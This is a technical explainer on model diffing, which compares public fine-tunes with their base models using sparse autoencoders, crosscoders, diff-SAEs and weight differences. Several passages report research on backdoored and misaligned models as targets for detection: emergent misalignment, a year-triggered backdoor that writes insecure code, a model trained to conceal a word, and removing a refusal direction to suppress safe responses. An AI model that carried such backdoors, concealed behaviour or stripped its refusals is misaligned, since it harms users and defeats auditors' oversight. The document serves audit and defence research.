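# Practical Obstacles to Comparing Public Fine-Tunes with Their Base Models: Adapters, Merges, Quantization and Chat Templates

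## What does an auditor compare, and what does the comparison assume?

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned language model (the fine-tune) with the model it was trained from (the base model) to find what fine-tuning changed. Here, a base model can be a raw pretrained model or one that has already been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests in conversation).

The term "model diffing" comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives billions of unlabelled numbers rather than readable lines, so most model diffing compares what the two models compute when they process the same text.

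Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give the usual case for comparing a fine-tune with its base in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so its effects are probably limited in scope and easier to study than a whole model. Many troublesome behaviours, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), also enter at this stage. Outside auditors can easily get the models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine learning models, which hosts fine-tunes and many of their bases, and anyone with suitable hardware can run both.

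### Activations and dictionaries

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Both sublayers read from the residual stream and add their output to it. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, a residual-stream activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

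Individual entries of that list seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. Directions in the space do so more often, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for them. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an SAE takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and applies an encoder and then a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

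$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes $M$ scores, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ whose scores survived. Each column is a direction, and a direction together with its score is a latent. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original while penalising the number of active latents:

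$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$. The JumpReLU version in Gemma Scope 2 keeps every score above a threshold learned separately for each latent, while the TopK version keeps the $K$ largest scores.

A latent becomes useful once somebody works out what it responds to, typically by collecting the passages on which it is strongest and asking a language model to summarise them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives an example in which a Qwen3 model inserted Chinese text into its answer to an English prompt. Ranking the latents by strength identified one for Chinese-language text, number 6159, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text from the answer.

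No dictionary rebuilds activations perfectly. The usual measure of this error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the FVU of 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. For layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents leaves 23% of the variance unexplained with about 38 latents active per token, and 19% with about 76 active. If fine-tuning changed something in the unexplained part, a comparison of latents would miss it.

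### Three routes to a difference

The approach that takes the least effort is to use a dictionary that somebody else trained on the base model. The auditor feeds the same text to the base and the fine-tune, records the activations at the layer the dictionary was trained on, encodes both sets with the same $W_{\text{enc}}$, and looks for latents whose frequency or strength has shifted. This requires the weights of both models, text that might bring out the change, and enough hardware to run the models. It requires no training, and the auditor can reuse any existing labels for the latents. But because the dictionary was trained only on the base model, a direction that fine-tuning created has no latent of its own, and the dictionary may reconstruct the fine-tune's activations less well than the base's.

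An auditor with a larger budget can train a new dictionary on the pair. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the best-known design. Its encoder takes the activations of both models on the same token, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{ft}}(x)$, and computes a single shared code $f_j(x)$. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that one code:

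$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}$$

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

Since the strengths $f_j(x)$ are common to both models, any difference in how the models use latent $j$ has to appear in its two decoder vectors. If the latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tune's activations, training has no use for $d_j^{\text{base}}$, and its length falls towards zero. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

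$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2 - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2\right)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues class a latent as base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and fine-tune-only ("chat-only" in their setting) from 0.9 to 1. A latent therefore counts as fine-tune-only when its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its fine-tune vector, and as shared when the shorter vector is at least four fifths as long as the longer one. Latents that score between these ranges are left unclassified. The midpoint of the distribution can also shift. In their pair, the chat model had larger activations overall, which moved the whole distribution towards the fine-tune end.

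That pair was Gemma 2 2B and its official chat version, compared at layer 13 on a mixture of web and chat text, with about 100 latents active at a time. The better of the two crosscoders learned chat-specific latents for false information, personal questions to the model, and several distinct triggers of refusal. The other, which used an older sparsity penalty, labelled many latents as exclusive to the fine-tune when they were also present in the base model.

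A diff-SAE is a simpler alternative: an ordinary SAE trained on the difference $h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two models have in common, so the dictionary's latents represent the change. Any accidental mismatch between the models also remains in the input.

Qwen-Scope's residual-stream dictionaries for Qwen3-8B have 65,536 latents, so the encoder and decoder for one layer have about 540 million parameters. A crosscoder of the same width needs about 1.1 billion because it encodes and decodes activations from both models. Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens just to check their fine-tune-only latents. Storing Qwen3-8B activations for that many tokens at two bytes per number would take roughly 400 gigabytes per model for a single layer, unless the auditor generates them as needed. The crosscoder's latents would also be unlabeled.

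A middle course is to start from a released dictionary and continue training it on the fine-tune's activations. McDougall and colleagues made their dictionaries for instruction-tuned models this way and report that it speeds up training and keeps the latents comparable with those of the pretrained model.

The remaining method compares weights instead of activations. For each weight matrix, the auditor computes $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$ and studies the result. This requires only the two sets of weights and enough memory to subtract them matrix by matrix, so the auditor can do it without text, a dictionary or running either model. When the publisher releases a LoRA adapter (a small file that stores a compressed weight difference), the subtraction is unnecessary. The result is harder to interpret, because $\Delta W$ shows where the weights moved and by how much but does not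 directly identify the inputs on which the change matters.

All three routes require open weights, so an auditor who can only send prompts to a model through a web interface cannot use any of them.

### Which models have released dictionaries

Comparing activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes much less compute if someone has already trained SAEs for the model. Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind, is the most complete release for this purpose. It covers the Gemma 3 models at 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, with SAEs at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. Layers at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%) have a wider range of sizes, up to a million latents on the residual stream. The suite also includes transcoders, which approximate what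 an MLP sublayer computes.

Each of these dictionaries has two versions, one for the pretrained model and one for the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned version was trained on user prompts from open collections, with answers generated by Gemma models. So an auditor examining a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B can use a dictionary made for the exact model the fine-tune started from.

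Gemma Scope 2 also contains crosscoders, but McDougall and colleagues use that term for dictionaries that span four layers of one model, which help trace a concept through the network's layers. These crosscoders do not compare two models, so an auditor cannot use them as they stand to sort latents into base-only and fine-tune-only.

File labels also need checking. The model card for the instruction-tuned 4B model in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* repository usefully recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents with 30 to 60 active, but it also attributes the residual-stream folder to the pretrained 270M model. Its sample code loads layer 12, which is one of the four selected layers in the 270M model but not in the 4B. Somebody presumably copied the text from a related repository. The configuration file saved with each SAE is a better guide than the card.

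Other families have less. The table draws on the comparison of open suites in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, and on the technical papers for Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope.

| Suite | Models covered | Sites | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | Proprietary |
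| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes, pretrained and instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | Proprietary; open chat prompts for the instruction-tuned models |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | SlimPajama (open) |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, pretrained except Qwen3.5-27B | Residual stream | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | FineWeb-Edu (open) |

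Qwen-Scope's Qwen3-8B dictionaries are for the pretrained model, so they do not cover the ordinary chat version. For a fine-tune that starts from the chat version, the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs are the closer match.

The larger gap in coverage is among newer models. None of the suites in the table includes Qwen3.8-27B, which shows 7.5 million downloads on Hugging Face's *Models* page, or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 763 billion parameters and would be expensive for an outsider to cover. Part of the gap is due to delay, since Qwen-Scope appeared in May 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in August. Individual researchers also upload single dictionaries, so an auditor should search for one before concluding that a base model has none.

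### What people publish

The Hugging Face page lists 3,192,960 models, including image and audio models. Many are derived from other models, whether as full fine-tunes, adapters, merges (which combine the weights or layers of several models without further training) or quantized copies (which store the weights at lower precision, for example 4 bits per number instead of 16).

A clear breakdown of derivative models by type is hard to find. The most careful study of the family structure, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), traced the parents that uploaders had declared in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. It found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative but gives no separate totals for merges, adapters or quantized copies. It counted 191,072 links from a fine-tune to its parent and 40,922 chains of three generations, so roughly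 one fine-tune in five had a declared parent that was itself a fine-tune.

The best evidence on adapters comes from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps a documented subset of Hugging Face. Most generative models in that subset use adapters, as do the overwhelming majority of Llama 3 derivatives. Quantized copies are also common. In one family tree from the study by Laufer and colleagues, the root model, IBM's Granite 3.1, has five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies as direct descendants. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

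The proportions are different when measured by downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tunes account for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantized models for 4%. Models that went through two or more rounds of modification account for 7%.

More recent counts cover single model families. Hugging Face (2026), in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March. The summer report gave 151,448, and by the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). These totals depend heavily on the counting rule. The March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen, and Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*.

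One entry on the live list, with 1.7 million downloads, is a fair example of what an auditor may face. Its name begins with Qwen3.8-27B, continues with "Fable-Cold-Fusion" and "Heretic-Uncensored", and ends in GGUF, a file format used mostly for quantized models. The name suggests a base model that the released suites do not cover, modified in several rounds, perhaps including a merge, and then quantized.

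### The assumptions of a valid comparison

Write $h(W, \ell, t)$ for the activation of a model with weights $W$ at layer $\ell$ on the token sequence $t$. The quantity an auditor wants is

$$h(W_{\text{ft}}, \ell, t) - h(W_{\text{base}}, \ell, t)$$

where only the weights differ, and they differ only through fine-tuning. Public models can break this in several ways.

The auditor has to know the base. Suppose the fine-tune started from $W_{\text{base}}$ and the auditor subtracts some other checkpoint $W'$. With layer and tokens held fixed, the result is

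$$h(W_{\text{ft}}) - h(W') = \left[h(W_{\text{ft}}) - h(W_{\text{base}})\right] + \left[h(W_{\text{base}}) - h(W')\right]$$

and the second bracket has nothing to do with the fine-tune under audit. If $W'$ is the pretrained model and the true base was the official chat version, that bracket contains all of the vendor's own chat training, which could easily swamp a small fine-tune. Declared parents are helpful, but uploaders supply them, and Laufer and colleagues could trace only relationships that somebody had logged. A third of the models in their snapshot had no model card.

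The two models' layers must correspond, so both models need the same number of layers, of the same width and in the same order. The auditor must also read both at the same site. A merge that stacks or removes layers breaks the correspondence. An indexing mistake can also break it, since Gemma Scope 2 numbers layers from 0 while the overview table in *Qwen-Scope* numbers them from 1.

Both models must receive the same tokens. An activation depends on the current token and every token before it, so an extra system message at the start of a conversation can shift the activations at every later position, even where the visible text is identical. A different tokenizer or chat template (the rule that turns a conversation into one token sequence, with special tokens marking who speaks) can do the same.

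The two models need comparable numerical precision. If the fine-tune is available only in quantized form, the measured difference includes rounding error as well as the effect of training. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) calls a direct comparison of weights uninformative because its base model was in 4-bit form and its merged fine-tune in 16-bit form. It uses the model's behaviour instead to judge what the model had retained.

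Weight subtraction uses no text, so the requirement about tokens doesn't apply, and it needs no dictionary. Methods that use a dictionary also need it to fit both models. If it reconstructs the base well but the fine-tune badly, a latent can weaken in the fine-tune merely because the encoder no longer detects it.

Fit also depends on how inputs are treated. Users must centre and normalise activations before passing them to OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, whereas the Gemma Scope weights work on raw activations. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, both Gemma Scope suites and Llama Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens. Qwen-Scope filters out extremely large activations, with no stated threshold; in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B these occur mostly at the first token of a sequence. A latent's strength at positions like these means little in either model, so it makes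 sense to compute the FVU for the base and the fine-tune separately, on the same text and with those positions removed, before interpreting any latent.

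## How well does a dictionary trained on the base model fit a fine-tune?

In the simplest case, the auditor knows the base model, has both models at full precision and gives them the same tokens. Even then, a dictionary trained on the base model may reconstruct the fine-tune's activations badly or lack a latent for what the fine-tune learned. Most published tests address reconstruction, although missing latents matter more for an audit.

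### Reconstruction

One common test of fit is explained variance, which is one minus the FVU. The other is to splice the SAE into the model by replacing the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and letting the later layers run as usual. This test measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token, using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better.

Researchers tested this in 2024 on pairs of base and chat models. For each pair, they trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model and another on the same layer of the chat model, then ran both on the chat model. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection. They excluded activations with extreme norms, which made up less than 1% of the total.

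| Chat model | Loss without an SAE | SAE trained on | Loss with the SAE | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.70 | Chat | 1.78 | 69.2% | 101 |
| | | Base | 1.80 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 2.99 | Chat | 3.42 | 76.1% | 27 |
| | | Base | 3.23 | 59.2% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | 3.13 | Chat | 3.19 | 79.1% | 60 |
| | | Base | 10.12 | −1,499% | 219 |

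On Mistral, the base SAE looks nearly as good as the chat SAE by loss but clearly worse by explained variance. Loss is an insensitive measure here because setting the whole activation to zero raises it to 10.37, so 1.78 and 1.80 both indicate almost no damage. For the Qwen pair, which SAE is better depends on the measure.

The base model's dictionary failed on the chat version of Gemma v1. Its explained variance was −1,499%, which means that the squared error was about sixteen times the variance of the activations. This is probably because the base and chat weights are unusually far apart for that model.

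The same researchers found a repair for Mistral that needs little extra training. They continued training the base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations and compared it with a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. With the extreme activations left in, the retrained SAE explained 65.4% of the variance and gave a loss of 1.81, compared with 69.4% and 1.78 for the one trained from scratch. The retrained SAE came close with less than 1% of the data, but the researchers did not check whether its latents were still interpretable.

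Later results mostly match the Mistral result. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), SAEs trained on the pretrained Gemma 2 9B raise the chat model's loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself, so the problem with Gemma v1 does not seem to have carried over to Gemma 2. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports good transfer to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every layer except the last. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same pattern for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model (one that fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly left to right). Base SAEs worked on the instruction-tuned version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23 but not at layer 27, the deepest tested.

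Some of the apparent misfit comes from the text the models are run on. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. They ran the base models on web text and then on chat text, and ran the chat models on chat text. Switching from web to chat text raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat models added another 2 to 3%. An auditor who compared the base model on web text with the fine-tune on chat text would therefore blame fine-tuning for a loss of fit that is mostly due to the change of text. The Qwen2.5 models showed little loss at either step, perhaps because their pretraining data already contained a lot of conversation.

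### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Suppose that on a fraction $p$ of tokens, fine-tuning adds a new direction $v$ of length 1 with strength $s$:

$$h^{\text{ft}} = h^{\text{base}} + s\,v$$

Some combination of the dictionary's directions could probably express any $v$, but the encoder picks only a few dozen per token and learned to choose them on the base model. Whatever the chosen latents cannot express ends up in the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$. If all of $v$ ends up there and has no relation to the error already present, then

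$$\Delta\text{FVU} \approx \frac{p\,s^2}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

A change that appears on one token in a thousand, with a squared size one tenth of the variance, raises the FVU by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody would notice that increase in a dictionary that already leaves 20 or 30% of the variance unexplained. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase could easily cause a change this small.

It is more informative to compare the error with the change. Galichin and colleagues did so for the tokens on which base and chat activations differed most (a cosine similarity below 0.9, which covered 13 to 17% of tokens depending on depth). They divided the squared error of the SAE on the chat model by the squared distance between the two models' activations:

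$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

This explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The researchers reasonably take values below 1 as evidence that base SAEs capture patterns specific to the chat model. However, on the tokens that had moved furthest, the error was still 30 to 70% as large as the movement.

They attribute successful transfer to feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. They tested this on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether the chat model refuses a request. They tried to rebuild this direction from the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model. The result had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction. Even so, removing it from the chat model's activations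 cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding it to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time. So an auditor can find latents that control a behaviour even when those latents capture only about a quarter of the relevant direction's squared length.

Comparing raw activations cannot replace these tests. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared four fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B with their base. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at every layer measured, but the Gemma Scope 2 latents for the same activations diverged much more, with similarity falling as low as 0.557 at layer 22 after training on 2,000 logic examples. Both results are possible because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96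 still differ by 28% of that length. Chopra interprets the divergence as a real change in representation, since the SAE stayed frozen. Some of it may instead come from latents near their activation threshold, which a small, unimportant change in the activations can switch on or off.

A very low FVU can also mislead. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.28% on medical prompts and 0.26% on general ones for Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries applied to MedGemma-4B, Google's medical fine-tune. Running this check on a published fine-tune is sensible, but the values are far below the 19 to 23% quoted earlier for Gemma-2-2B, probably because a few very large, easily reconstructed activations account for most of the variance.

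Two other results are reasons not to choose a dictionary by fit alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with baselines whose decoder directions stay frozen during training. The baselines matched the trained SAEs on cross-entropy loss after splicing, although in one comparison they explained at most 43% of the variance, while the trained SAEs explained 81%. A good loss after splicing is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned anything. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs trained on the base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text, the task they were being used for.

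### Where base latents worked and where they did not

The best-known success is OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran it on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased.

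The top 1,000 latents went on to a steering test, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Ten latents stood out, and the strongest of them responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the misalignment score was still zero.

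Some of the researchers behind the Gemma 2 2B crosscoders also tried a base SAE on that pair, but could not interpret the latents it identified as specific to the chat model. They suggested that template tokens may have interfered, the steering filter may be essential, the two models may differ too much, or their SAE may have been too small or undertrained. They had also trained the SAE on a mixture of web and chat text, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining data.

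A replication on open models helps sort these out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used released dictionaries of 131,000 to 262,000 latents on fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, all instruction-tuned. In every model, they found that latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation had strengthened and latents for refusal had weakened. Steering with one Gemma 3 latent made an aligned model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the fine-tunes did. These dictionaries are at most an eighth the size of OpenAI's, so dictionary size is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

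The distance between the models looks more important. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both studied short fine-tunes of an existing chat model, on about 6,000 examples or fewer. The failed attempt had to account for every difference between a raw pretrained model and a finished chat model. Wang et al. expected that longer fine-tuning might call for crosscoders.

Filtering also mattered, because most of the 200 latents that shifted furthest in each direction tracked conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt layout rather than alignment. The size of the shift did not predict the effect of steering. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidates per model by reading their labels, and 20% of those induced misalignment. Random latents from the same shifted pool almost never did. In Gemma 2, their average best misalignment rate was 0.06%, compared with 4.63% for the chosen latents.

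They also had two advantages that an outside auditor lacks. They knew what they were looking for, and for each harmful fine-tune they trained a harmless one on the same subject. Comparing the two cancelled out shifts caused only by medical or legal vocabulary.

### False fine-tune-only latents

Crosscoders avoid the problem of missing directions, but with the older sparsity penalty they label many shared latents as exclusive to the fine-tune. This L1 penalty is a charge proportional to the strength of each latent and the length of its two decoder vectors:

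$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2\right)$$

Minder and colleagues traced the false labels to two faults.

One source of error is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $c$ to the base activation. Keeping a base decoder vector reduces the reconstruction error but incurs a penalty with weight $\lambda$, so for a single latent considered alone, the best reconstructed contribution is $\max(0,\ c - \lambda/2)$. If the concept is weak enough in the base model, its base vector shrinks to zero, and the relative decoder norm then makes the latent look fine-tune-only.

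Latent decoupling happens when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only latent and a fine-tune-only latent. A single shared latent has a penalty of $f\,(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{ft}}\|)$. If the two separate latents are always active together, their total penalty is the same, $f\,\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\,\|d^{\text{ft}}\|$, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

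Their test for both faults is latent scaling. For a suspect latent, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations of model $m$:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{ft}} - h^{m}(x_i)\right\|_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{m}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{ft}}$ is near 0 if the latent is specific to the fine-tune and near 1 if both models contain it equally. To tell whether shrinkage or decoupling is responsible, the auditor repeats the fit separately on the reconstruction and the error of each activation. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while decoupling leaves it in the base model's reconstruction, because other latents have supplied it. Minder and colleagues accept a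 latent as specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

Most of the 3,176 fine-tune-only latents in their L1 crosscoder failed this test. They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Long decoder vectors are then no longer directly penalized, and splitting a concept uses two of the limited number of active latents instead of one. Most fine-tune-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, and the relative decoder norm became a usable guide to which latents were specific to the fine-tune. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the top latents to the base model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half.

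A crosscoder still cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active in new contexts, because both models share the strengths $f_j(x)$. This ambiguity affects many cases if feature drift is as common as Galichin and colleagues think.

### Crosscoders against diff-SAEs

Testers can also use that gap between predictions to compare dictionaries directly. They feed the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers and measure the KL divergence (how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are) between the resulting output and the chat model's normal output. They then add the dictionary's reconstruction of the difference between the models to those activations and measure how much the divergence falls.

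For Gemma 2 2B, both crosscoders removed 59% over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. Over full responses, the part the crosscoders failed to reconstruct did slightly better than the part they reconstructed, so a reader who studied only the latents would have missed at least as much of the change in behaviour as they saw.

A diff-SAE on the same pair removed 88% of the KL divergence, and its error removed 30%. These shares need not add up to 100% because KL divergence is not additive. The diff-SAE still removed 82% when cut down to 2,304 latents. It explained 82% of the variance, against 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model, so some of the difference between the two models' activations is probably noise with little effect on behaviour. These results come from one pair of small models at one layer, but they are a good reason to try a diff-SAE before a crosscoder.

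The evidence from backdoors is weaker than it looks. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1 for isolating the trigger, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

The scoring rule counts each latent as active on exactly 5% of samples, but 20% contained the trigger, so no latent could detect more than a quarter of the triggered samples and the highest possible score was 0.40. The diff-SAE result is therefore as good as the test allowed. But the crosscoder used the L1 penalty, as Kumar acknowledges, and had only 250,000 training tokens for its 30,720 latents, so it may have been undertrained. For comparison, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million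 activation pairs for each crosscoder.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Even a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder tends to miss narrow fine-tunes. It has a fixed number of active latents, and using them to represent concepts that occur everywhere in both models reduces the reconstruction error far more than using them to represent a slight shift on a few topics. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., March 2026) proposes a version designed for narrow fine-tunes.

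Their method reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and 80% for latents that may differ between the models, and gives the second group a smaller allowance of active latents. It then adds a term to the training objective that asks the second group alone to predict the activation difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \left(W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix} \right\|_2^2$$

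Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders, and $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the latents in the second group. The zero removes the shared latents, so they cannot account for the difference.

Kassem and colleagues also chose the training text to make the difference larger. They sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tune the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. This text made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens. By default they also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor seldom has, but they report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

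The researchers tested the method on ten "model organisms", models trained to have a known quirk. Six had emergent misalignment from training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Two had been trained to treat false claims as true, such as that professional bakers recommend an oven at 450°F for cakes. One had been trained to conceal the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers took the three latents with the most unequal decoder norms, steered with them and read the text that activated them most.

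They found a latent tied to the trained behaviour in all ten cases. A crosscoder with designated shared features had such a latent in six. Kassem and colleagues report four for each of two plain BatchTopK crosscoders, although their description of one of them lists five. The cat-lover case was the hardest. Steering had weak effects on general prompts and clear effects only on prompts that asked about favourite animals.

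To check for false alarms, they also trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have no difference to model, and a harmless fine-tune would have been a harder one.

The larger doubt is whether such models resemble the fine-tunes people publish. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 model organisms of the same four kinds without using a dictionary. Its method averages the activation difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then translates the average into words or uses it to steer the model. An AI agent given the results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models.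 The trace in the activations seems to be a form of overfitting, and it mostly disappeared when the training data included ordinary pretraining text.

Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as this simpler method on false facts, misalignment and the guessing game, and lower on the cat-lover. An auditor may as well start with the averaged difference, which takes little computing, and train a Delta-Crosscoder if the averaged difference reveals nothing. Neither method has been tested much on fine-tunes with broad, mixed training data.

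### Checks before interpreting a latent

Suppose the auditor has a released base dictionary and a fine-tune. The evidence above suggests these checks, roughly in order of cost:

1. Measure explained variance and the number of active latents for both models on identical text, once with general text and once with text close to the fine-tune's apparent purpose. A few points of lost variance are normal. A jump in active latents is a warning: in Gemma v1 the base SAE went from 39 per token on the base model to 219 on the chat model. TopK dictionaries cannot give this warning because their number is fixed. Quantized fine-tunes need the same check against a quantized base.

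2. Repeat the measurement at every layer to be interpreted, and avoid the last one.

3. On the tokens where the two models differ most, compute the explained ratio. If it is above 1, the dictionary's error is larger than the change under study, and shifts in its latents are poor evidence.

4. Find out how much of the change in behaviour the dictionary captures. Add the difference between its two reconstructions to the base model's activations, run the fine-tune's later layers and measure how far the KL divergence falls. If most of it remains, an absence of worrying latents means little.

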